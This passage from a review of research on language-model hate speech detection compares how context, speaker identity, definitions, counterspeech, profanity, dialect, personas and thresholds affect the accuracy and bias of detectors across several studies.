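Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, tested this kind of background on the tweets in Latent Hatred and on 10,995 memes, half of them misogynous. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for a neutral explanation of each post, without mentioning hate speech. They then gave the explanation to a small classifier trained on the dataset, in one of four ways. The scores are macro-F1.

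| Method | Tweets | Memes |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier sees only the post | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Append the explanation to the post and encode both together | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Encode the post and the explanation separately, then join the results | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Insert the encoded explanation ahead of the post's words, inside the encoder | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Have Gemini rewrite the post to include the explanation | 0.71 | 0.83 |
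| Have Gemini judge the post, with no classifier | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Encoding each tweet and its explanation separately worked best. The explanations averaged 78 tokens (words or parts of words) and the tweets 17, so encoding them together probably captures mostly the explanation. The 3-point gain on tweets is modest, since an older method that added information from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday concepts, had already gained 2 points.

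The 6-point gain on memes may have come mostly from a better description of the picture rather than from background knowledge. Gemini had the picture when it wrote the explanation, while the classifier had only the meme's words and a caption.

Explanations also caused new errors. In a test set of about 4,300 tweets, the best method missed 158 hateful tweets that the classifier had caught without an explanation, and flagged 187 harmless ones that the classifier had not flagged. It missed "Yes kill all Christians", perhaps because a calm explanation made the whole input look descriptive. It also flagged a tweet warning that becoming a "groyper", a member of a far-right movement, ruins people's lives, once the explanation described the movement's ideology.

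On tweets, the classifier without explanations did slightly better than Gemini, which had the background knowledge but no training on the labels. This fits the training view, but the result was reversed on memes. Earlier studies that gave classifiers real conversations also had mixed results. Brook and Markov list gains of 2 to 6 F1 points from adding article titles, usernames or previous comments, but context did not help in the 2020 Wikipedia study, and it made Menini and colleagues' classifiers worse.

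A web search can supply facts that a model never learned. *LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o search the web and write notes on the cultural background of Korean comments. One comment called for "rooting out" pro-Japanese collaborators. An Indonesian and a German student found it offensive, but Korean annotators had not labelled it offensive. Koreans widely condemn those who collaborated with Japan's colonial rule.

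On 12 comments, the notes raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 67% to 92% and that of three non-Korean moderators from 22% to 61%. The test was tiny, and GPT-4o's gain was only nine more correct answers out of 36. The moderators first scored far below chance because they could answer "I don't know", and they had already seen the comments once before they got the notes.

A larger test of 171 comments showed a smaller effect. Three runs of GPT-4o with the notes agreed on 143 comments and were right on 78% of those, compared with 72% for GPT-4o without notes. Nearly all the gain came from comments about memes and slang, where accuracy rose from 65% to 81%. Accuracy stayed at 76% on comments that depended on Korean names and events, perhaps because GPT-4o already knew the facts.

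### The speaker

In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) studied how information about the speaker affects a model's verdict. They took 3,000 English sentences, 600 of them hateful, and marked each as coming from an Indian, Singaporean, British, Jamaican or African-American speaker. One version stated the ethnicity, as in "The Indian person said", and another put the sentence into a dialect. The table shows how often the verdict changed, from the least to the most affected ethnicity.

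| Model | Ethnicity stated | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12–24% | 12–15% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10–13% | 20–23% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3–4% | 9–13% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 8–11% |

Malik and colleagues consider a model more robust when its labels change less often, and the larger and newer models did better on that measure. But a detector that never changed its labels would fail on reclaimed slurs, which Dorn and colleagues' annotators judged very differently depending on who wrote them.

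A model that changes its verdict on a text because of who the speaker is uses context correctly if people who know who the speaker is would also change theirs. This usually depends on how the speaker is related to the group the text is about. If the change depends only on the speaker's own group, it is prejudice. Llama 3 8B judged "I would put it back in after the procedure" hateful in an African-American dialect, although the sentence mentions no group and nothing about the speaker's ethnicity could justify that verdict.

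The speaker's identity shouldn't change every verdict on a slur either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, annotators who considered a post derogatory tended to treat it the same way regardless of who had written it. A fair test therefore needs human verdicts on each pairing of text and speaker. Malik and colleagues had none for their marked versions, so it is unknown how many of the changes were right.

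Some of the changes had other causes. Adding "The Indian person said" turns a sentence into a quotation, which could affect the verdict by itself, and the study had no version with just "The person said" for comparison. A language model wrote the dialect versions, and 372 of the 15,000 were refusals to produce offensive text. A detector should call a refusal harmless, so if most refusals replaced hateful sentences, they could account for up to 2.5 of the roughly 10 points by which dialect changed GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts.

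### Rules and definitions

A prompt can also supply the definition the annotators used. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets. Annotators had labelled the tweets using the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, which many governments have adopted and some critics consider a threat to free speech.

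The definition alone left most models' F1 unchanged or slightly lower. Adding the alliance's list of examples helped most models but hurt Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 24B. A third prompt kept the definition and examples and added five steps for the model to follow:

1. Break the post into parts to see how the author writes.
2. Look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotation and news reporting.
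3. Decide whether the post promotes antisemitism or raises awareness of it.
4. Compare the post with the definition and examples.
5. Judge the author's attitude towards Jews.

The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an F1 of 0.66 with these steps, 0.09 higher than with the definition and examples alone. Patel and colleagues then removed one step at a time. The second, third and fifth steps mattered most, while most models seemed to do better without the instruction to compare the post with the definition. Advice on how to read a post helped the models more than instructions to apply the rule, which fits the comprehension view.

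Llama with the five steps also narrowly beat a GPT-3.5 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to detect antisemitism, by 0.72 to 0.70 on 6,941 of the tweets. This is only weak evidence against the training view, because the fine-tuned model was trained on a different dataset, while Patel and colleagues developed their prompt on the collection they tested it on. The annotators could also see images, links and replies that the models were not given. Some of the models' explanations included requests for more context, and Patel and colleagues agreed that the posts needed it.

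A general definition leaves many borderline cases undecided, so *CHAIRO* (Mou and Wu, 2026) derives a specific rule for each post from similar cases. Mou and Wu fine-tune Qwen3-8B to produce similar cases, have a second model write a rule that fits them, and fine-tune Qwen again on the rules. On a dataset covering politics, pornography, violence, gambling and bias, this gave an average F1 of 89.2, compared with 83.9 for fine-tuning without rules.

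The rules also helped a model that had not been fine-tuned, raising its F1 from 74.3 to 88.7. Rules based on one post at a time raised it only to 75.1. This is not strong evidence for supplying better rules, because the rules reveal the answer. In the paper's example, a post argues that discriminating against people with low exam scores doesn't count as discrimination. The "rule" is a judgment that this post indirectly discriminates against a group, and it comes from a system trained on the dataset's labels. The premises added in the SoftHateBench experiment had the same problem.

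A fixed rulebook avoids this problem because its author writes it before seeing the test posts. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon used several hundred labelled posts from HateXplain to expand a short policy into a detailed one, with exceptions for self-reference and for posts that condemn bigotry. Classification with the longer policy reached a macro-F1 of 68 on HateXplain's three labels, close to the 69% accuracy of Muhumuza and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT models, though the measures differ. Disagreement among HateXplain's annotators probably limits both results. Chance and Chang found that definitions changed the models' explanations of reclaimed slurs more than their verdicts.

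### What platforms cannot or should not supply

Platforms already have the parent comment, the video's title and their own rules, but they don't know that two users are cousins, or that one threatened the other at school last week. In an end-to-end encrypted chat, they can't read the previous message.

A user's identity is just as difficult to supply. A platform could ask its users, but some would be in danger if the answer leaked, and an abuser could claim to belong to a group to use slurs against it. The platform could instead infer identity from what people write. If 5% of users belong to a group, and a program recognises 90% of them but wrongly marks 5% of everyone else, fewer than half of the people it marks would be members. A more accurate program would create a more dangerous list, especially in countries where homosexuality is a crime. EU data protection law also restricts the processing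 of data that reveal ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, even when the purpose is to protect people.

Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic withheld user IDs from the models, but they suggest that summaries of user profiles, conversation threads or linked news could improve detection. Profile summaries raise much greater privacy concerns than public threads, because they may combine years of a person's posts into one file, while a public thread is already visible to everyone in it.

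A platform can often use information that reveals much less than two users' message history, such as whether they follow each other. But this is a less reliable sign of friendship, so it may not reduce errors. The platform can also rely on reports from recipients. Someone who receives "You're so dead tomorrow" usually knows whether it is a joke and can choose to share that context. This doesn't work for hateful posts in a group where everyone agrees with them, because nobody there will report them.

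### An experiment that could decide between the views

Most of the studies above lack a second set of human labels. In a decisive experiment, one group of people would label texts alone, and another would label the same texts in their real context. A range of models, some fine-tuned and others only prompted, would then judge both versions.

The experiment would measure how often context changes each model's verdict, both when it changes people's verdicts and when it doesn't. Adding context from an unrelated conversation would show how much any extra text affects the verdict. If more capable models matched people's changes more closely, that would support the comprehension view. A large advantage for fine-tuned models would support the training view. The *VASTU* study provides some limited support for the training view, because the parent comment helped its fine-tuned models more than its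 prompted ones. The samples would have to be large, because if context changes 5% of labels, 8,000 texts provide only about 400 changes.

Suvarna and colleagues came close to this design with *ModelCitizens*. They took 2,520 posts from ToxiGen and had GPT-4o write a harmful and a harmless conversation around each one. After removing poor conversations, they had 4,302 posts with context. People inside and outside the targeted group rated the posts first alone and then in context, and the in-group labels served as the standard.

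Suvarna and colleagues report that nine existing detectors were all less accurate on the posts with context than on the whole test set. GPT-4o scored 64.2% on these posts, and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 65.2%. About 60% of the posts were harmless, so labeling every post harmless would have been almost as accurate. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Suvarna and colleagues fine-tuned on the dataset scored 74.5%.

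The fine-tuned model's advantage seems to come entirely from the posts with context. If those posts make up the same share of the test set as of the whole dataset, o4-mini was right on about 77% of the posts without context and the fine-tuned Llama on about 76%. These estimates could easily be off by several points, because the test set has only about 250 posts without context. The pattern supports the training view, but Llama could also have learned how GPT-4o writes conversations.

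*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used real conversations and newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Seven language models labelled replies from Civil Comments with and without the parent comment. Xenos and colleagues had already collected human labels, also with and without the parent, for 9,903 of these replies. People who saw only the reply called 7.2% of the replies toxic, and people who also saw the parent called 1.2% toxic, if ties count as toxic.

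Supplying the parent comment didn't stop the models from treating the word "you" as a sign of toxicity, one of their main errors. Replies deeper in a thread contain "you" more often, so Haiku's labels made toxicity appear to rise with depth. They overstated the change by 1.29 percentage points per level of reply without the parent and by 1.59 with it. For Sonnet, the more capable model, the error was about 1.4 points with or without the parent. In a test without the parent, telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself made the error larger.

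Context also had opposite effects on people and models. When people saw only the reply, they were 2.5 times as likely to call it toxic if it answered a toxic comment, and this ratio rose to 3.4 when they also saw the comment. It fell from 1.5 to 1.2 for Haiku and from 1.7 to 1.3 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Yue and Vance suggest that a toxic reply looks less toxic to a model next to a toxic comment.

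These figures combine thousands of replies, so they don't show whether a model's labels changed on the same replies as people's did. Researchers could now check this, because Yue and Vance have released their labels and the ratings by Xenos and colleagues are public. Nearly 600 of the 9,903 replies, and possibly more, went from toxic to harmless once people saw the parent, which is enough to compare models on such changes. Only about 120 were toxic in context, too few to test precisely how well models detect harm that is apparent only from the conversation.

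## Whether language models understand more or only flag more

A detector can catch more harmful posts without understanding them better, by flagging more posts of every kind. In an invented example, two detectors check the same 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 5% |
| Harmful posts flagged | 600 | 900 |
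| Harmless posts flagged | 990 | 4,950 |
| Precision | 38% | 15% |

Detector B catches 300 more harmful posts than detector A but raises 3,960 more false alarms. If each detector's scores for harmful and harmless posts follow bell curves of equal width, lowering A's threshold until it flagged 5% of the harmless posts, as B does, would raise its recall to about 83%. On that assumption, flagging more posts accounts for roughly three quarters of B's lead in recall, and telling harmful posts from harmless ones better accounts for the rest.

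*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the tweets in Latent Hatred, one at a time. Llama caught 89% of the hateful tweets and Qwen 71%. But their precision implies that Llama also flagged about 60% of the harmless tweets, compared with 31% for Qwen. By the same bell-curve estimate, Qwen would have caught 90% of the hateful tweets if it had flagged harmless ones as readily as Llama did, so Llama's higher recall is not evidence that it understood the tweets better.

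A test without harmless texts, such as the main one in SoftHateBench, can't show whether a model understands more or only flags more. The most useful tests include harmless texts that closely resemble hateful ones.

### Counterspeech and other lookalikes

*Counterspeech* argues against hateful or false claims, and it often has to repeat them. For example, the sentence "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" contains an antisemitic claim word for word. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested trained classifiers and language models on hateful statements and experts' replies to them.

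| Detector | Hateful statements missed | Counterspeech wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 78% | 24% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 37% | 20% |
| RoBERTa trained on hate speech | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 13% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22% | 11% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 9% |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo missed less hate than the three classifiers and also flagged less counterspeech. A lower threshold can't produce that combination, so these two models probably understood the texts better. GPT-3.5 Instruct missed the least hate but flagged the most counterspeech, so its high recall may come more from a lower threshold than from better understanding.

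The test was small. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 90 texts of each kind. If so, GPT-4 had eight fewer false alarms and six fewer misses than RoBERTa, which could be partly luck. Its lead over Perspective is more convincing, with ten fewer false alarms and 15 fewer misses.

Gligorić and colleagues also asked the GPT models directly whether each text used hateful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had similar average error rates, 12% and 13%, and differed mainly in which error they made more often. GPT-4 mistook 20% of mentions for uses and 4% of uses for mentions, while GPT-3.5 Turbo mistook 7% of mentions for uses and 20% of uses for mentions. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the models' errors.

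HateCheck provides a larger comparison, because many of its hateful sentences have harmless lookalikes. Girón and colleagues ran both kinds of detector on it and reported AUC, which a detector can't raise by lowering its threshold to flag more sentences. Four encoders trained on another hate speech dataset scored between 0.66 and 0.75. Prompted language models without that training scored between 0.72 (1 billion parameters) and 0.88 (24 billion). This is good evidence that language models tell hate from its lookalikes better than encoders do, and that larger language models tend to do it better than smaller ones.

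The same models did much worse on HateXplain than on HateCheck, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.66. The encoders scored 0.68 to 0.73 on HateXplain, and neither group had trained on it. HateCheck contains only clear cases, but HateXplain's annotators disagreed on nearly half of the posts, so better comprehension seems to help most where people agree on the answer.

### Which sentences models get wrong

For a bachelor's thesis, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, Dragomir (2026) tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on all 3,728 sentences in HateCheck. The models judged each sentence seven times, each time with a different definition of hate speech in the prompt.

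Llama correctly flagged 81% to 89% of the implicit insults, depending on the definition, but it also flagged 66% to 97% of the sentences that quote hate to condemn it, such as "Statements like 'women are scum' are deeply hurtful". It may have flagged sentences because they name a group next to something hostile, rather than because it understood them. That would be enough to catch most implicit insults, and it would explain why Llama often flagged "Not all Muslims are terrorists".

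Llama got 355 sentences wrong whichever of the seven definitions it was given, and 195 of them quoted or referred to hate to reject it. Qwen got 228 wrong under every definition, including 135 of this kind.

Another 62 of Llama's 355 errors came from flagging abuse of individuals or of groups outside HateCheck's protected categories. Flagging these is an error for a hate speech detector, but a toxicity detector ought to flag "You are human garbage". The model may have understood the sentence here and applied a broader definition than the test's.

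### Swear words, identity terms and dialect

Language models' tendency to flag harmless text is well documented. According to *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), researchers usually attribute this to offensive words in the text, and few have looked for biases that go beyond single words.

Ye, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Profanity as a cue*, tested that explanation by varying profanity and hatefulness separately. "The fucking train is late again" is profane but harmless, while "Adam and Eve, not Adam and Steve" is hateful but contains no swear words. They sorted HateCheck's sentences into the four combinations, then hid the swear words in the profane sentences and added swear words to the clean ones. They ran Perspective, Llama Guard 3 and prompted Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on the resulting sentences.

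Adding a swear word to a harmless sentence made all the detectors much less accurate, but adding one to a hateful sentence had little effect on how the language models classified it. Hiding the swear words brought accuracy on harmless profane sentences close to 100% in many cases, but it also made every detector miss more of the hateful ones, Perspective most of all.

Larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones when swear words appeared in harmless sentences, the opposite of what the comprehension view predicts. Asking a model to reason step by step reduced the problem in the larger models but often made it worse in the smaller ones. Llama Guard 3, which Meta had trained for moderation, was the most robust overall, and that supports the training view.

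The prompted models ranged only from 8 to 14 billion parameters and just two came from the same family, so the evidence on model size is limited. The masking test is also flawed, because a slur seems to be the only hateful word in some of the hateful profane sentences, and hiding it may remove the hate itself. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that masking can change whether a sentence is hateful. Dragomir's results suggest a smaller problem with swearing, since Llama 3 was right on 80% to 95% of HateCheck's harmless profane sentences.

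On a real platform, swearing is a major source of false alarms. Tonneau and colleagues looked at the 0.5% of tweets that the best trained classifiers rated most hateful. On average, 38% of these tweets were offensive but did not attack a protected group, and others quoted or mentioned hate speech.

The names of groups can have the same effect as swear words. A classifier that sees "gay" mostly in abusive training examples may learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse, a problem researchers described in 2018. Becker and colleagues found that Perspective still has this problem. In one set of texts that language models wrote about gay people, it flagged 87 hateful texts and 508 harmless ones, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". GPT-5-mini's errors in their study were also mostly false flags, so the tendency isn't limited to older classifiers.

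Dialect is another source of false alarms. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect, so the classifiers had learned part of this bias from their labels. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used BERT classifier, which scored text in African American English 1.8 times as toxic on average as text in standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". These ratios measure bias only if the two sets of texts are equally hostile.

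Large language models may have a similar bias, but the evidence is less direct. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which predict which answers people will prefer and are used to train chatbots. These models were 4% less accurate on African American English and often scored the same content higher in mainstream English. A chatbot trained with these models could learn to treat the dialect as inferior, though that is different from judging it toxic. In the study by Malik and colleagues, dialect also changed some of GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, but some of those changes may not have been due to bias.

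### Newer models

The newest results suggest that models now flag far fewer harmless sentences that resemble hate speech. Wang and Song ran four Chinese models (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) on HateCheck in September 2026 (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*). Their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.953 to 0.966. Even if every error had been a false alarm, the lowest-scoring model would have flagged only about 9% of the harmless sentences, compared with 21% to 47% for the two older models in Dragomir's thesis.

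The improvement extends to counterspeech. MiniMax still wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate to condemn it (16%), but Llama 3 had flagged at least 66% of them under every definition, and Qwen 2.5 at least 53%. MiniMax's explanations show that it recognised the quotations but flagged the sentences for repeating the hateful phrase. These errors reflect a policy that many users would reject rather than a failure to understand the sentences.

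HateCheck has been public for years, so the newer models may have seen its sentences in training. Because Dragomir's models were small, it is also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from newer training methods and how much from size.

Wang and Song's main test used 421 sentence templates, each filled in turn with the names of seven groups. Since only the name changes, a model that flags a sentence about one group should flag it about the others. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but called the sentence hate speech when "trans people" replaced "women".

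Hy4 seems to need more evidence before it classifies hostility to women as hostility to a group. A lack of comprehension is an unlikely explanation, because the model had recognised the same wording as hateful when it was aimed at another group. A threshold that is too high for everything wouldn't explain the difference either.

Adding HateCheck's definition didn't close the gap. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but Hy4 didn't apply that part consistently. Hy4 did follow the definition in leaving out immigrants. It missed more hate against them, and its excess miss rate for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

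Most of the differences in false alarms between groups disappeared when Wang and Song compared the same sentences across groups. GLM, for example, flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, but eight of those 13 false alarms were sentences with reclaimed slurs. On this test at least, the names of groups no longer trigger many false alarms by themselves.

### Different verdicts on the same text

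If detection depended only on comprehension, capable models should agree on simple sentences. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested this by having seven systems score more than 1.3 million generated sentences that combined the names of 125 groups with hateful, neutral or positive phrases. The average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation model.

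Those averages make the disagreement look larger than it is, because two models can give a text the same score and still differ on whether to flag it. Mistral's moderation model flags a text when its score passes about 0.63, and OpenAI's flags it when the score passes about 0.40.

The positive sentences are more informative. Perspective and Mistral's moderation model gave them an average score of about 0.1, while the other five systems scored them below 0.02. GPT-4o scored the hateful sentences at 0.57, slightly higher than Perspective did, and the positive ones much lower than Perspective did. This suggests that GPT-4o separated hateful from positive sentences better, as in the counterspeech test.

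The systems disagreed most about sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was racial, especially one for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation model gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14. Both systems probably understood these sentences, but they differed on whether a slur is hateful regardless of the rest of the sentence, a disagreement that greater capability won't settle.

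A model's verdicts can change when the prompt tells it to play a character, or *persona*. *SubData* (2024) reports that three language models flagged more hate speech as left-leaning personas than as right-leaning ones. This pattern fits a general change in the threshold for flagging better than a tendency to protect particular groups. The choice of model mattered more than the persona's politics. On average, Llama flagged 49% of the hateful statements and Qwen flagged 20%.

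In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters personas based on the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. On one collection of hateful and merely offensive tweets, Qwen2.5 7B classified about 63% of the tweets differently under two personas whose descriptions differ in only one of four traits.

With one persona, the model's internal score for "yes" was higher than for "no" on every tweet, so it labeled them all hate speech. With the other, it must have labeled 63% of them as not hate speech. The first persona therefore had a recall of 100% without distinguishing between any two tweets. People vary too, but less. In a survey of 293 people, the strictest personality type called 67.5% of 20 posts hateful on average, and a few types called fewer than half hateful. A platform has no reason to give its moderation model a personality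 type, but the experiment shows how far a few irrelevant words can move a small model's threshold.

### Long inputs

A language model can read a whole thread at once, which should help it use context, but it can also miss the harmful part of a long input. Ghorbanpour and Fraser gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters numbered lists of unrelated sentences and asked which sentences were harmful. Most lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens long. When the researchers added harmless sentences but kept the number of harmful ones fixed, the models found fewer of the harmful ones.

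Despite the decline, the models may have read long inputs as well as short ones. The share of sentences they flagged stayed close to the true share of harmful ones. To keep the two shares close as harm becomes rarer, a detector has to apply a stricter threshold, so it would miss more of the harmful ones even if it read every sentence equally well.

The position of the harmful sentences gives cleaner evidence, because the length of the list and the share of harmful sentences were held constant. Llama 3 found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third of the list and least reliably in the last third. This is a weakness in how it handles long inputs. It may matter less in moderation, where the prompt usually identifies the comment to judge. A larger model might also do better.

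### Adjusting the threshold

If a model flags too much, its user can make it flag less. With a classifier that gives graded scores, this only requires raising the threshold for flagging. But reducing false alarms this way also increases misses, and on real tweets Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that kept both acceptably low.

Users of prompted models usually adjust strictness through the wording of the prompt, but the same wording affects models differently. When Dragomir used a definition based on Croatian criminal law, Llama 3 flagged 47% of harmless sentences, its highest rate under any definition, and missed 2% of the hateful ones. Qwen 2.5 flagged 21% of harmless sentences, its lowest rate, but missed 18% of the hateful ones. A platform would have to test each new prompt on labelled examples and retest its prompts whenever it changed models.

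Using one threshold for everybody can also be unfair. If a classifier gives higher scores to posts in one dialect, that threshold removes more harmless posts by people who write in it. Ghimire argues that the threshold, which seems neutral but is chosen by people, does more harm than the biased scores.

### Splitting the decision into separate questions

If the prompt is only "Is this hate speech?", the model has to combine several judgements in its own way. xList-Hate, a checklist by Girón and colleagues, separates these judgements into ten questions. One is whether the writer endorses the hateful message or only quotes or mocks it, the distinction that models miss in counterspeech.

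The checklist had a higher AUC than the single question in 37 of 40 comparisons across eight models and five datasets. On HateCheck, it raised the AUC of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from 0.88 to 0.96. The checklist therefore did more than make the models stricter or more lenient.

Splitting the question may explain only part of the gain. Each of the ten questions came with an explanation and a few examples, and a decision tree trained on labels from other datasets combined the answers. The single question had none of this help. A fairer comparison would give the single question the same examples and fit it to the same labels.

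Fine-tuning is also a strong alternative to the checklist. After training on Measuring Hate Speech, the largest of the datasets, all eight fine-tuned models had a higher average AUC on the other four datasets than the same models with the checklist. When the training data was HateXplain, the checklist did better for five of the eight. The checklist also requires ten model calls per text, which together took 0.2 to 2.7 seconds on a single graphics card.

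### Sending uncertain cases to people

A platform could use a model to decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to moderators. This works only if the model's confidence is lower where it is more likely to be wrong. A *calibrated* model is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%.

Wang and Song asked their four models for a confidence score with each verdict. For GLM and DeepSeek, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one more than 90% of the time. For MiniMax, the figure was 78%. MiniMax also gave 84% of its errors a confidence of 0.9 or more, so moderators who reviewed only verdicts below 0.9 would miss those errors. Reviewing only low-confidence verdicts would not remove the gap for women either, because the models gave similar confidence scores to their errors about women and their errors about other groups.

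Moderators could instead review the posts with the highest harm scores. *HateDay* (Tonneau et al., 2024) estimated that they would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. On the day studied, Twitter carried about 375 million public tweets, so moderators would have had to read more than 37 million. Reading the highest-scoring 1% would catch only 20% to 40% of hateful tweets in most languages.

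Tonneau and colleagues (2026) got a more hopeful result by trying to reduce how much hate people see, rather than how much exists. In their simulation, moderators first read tweets with high hate scores and early likes and replies. With the numbers of moderators that platforms reported, this would have prevented about a quarter of the exposure to hate. If moderators earned $20 an hour, preventing 80% of the exposure in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

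This plan needs a detector that can rank posts, even if its yes-or-no classifications are poor. Tonneau and colleagues used Perspective's identity-attack score, so once Perspective closes, a platform would need another model that gives usable scores.
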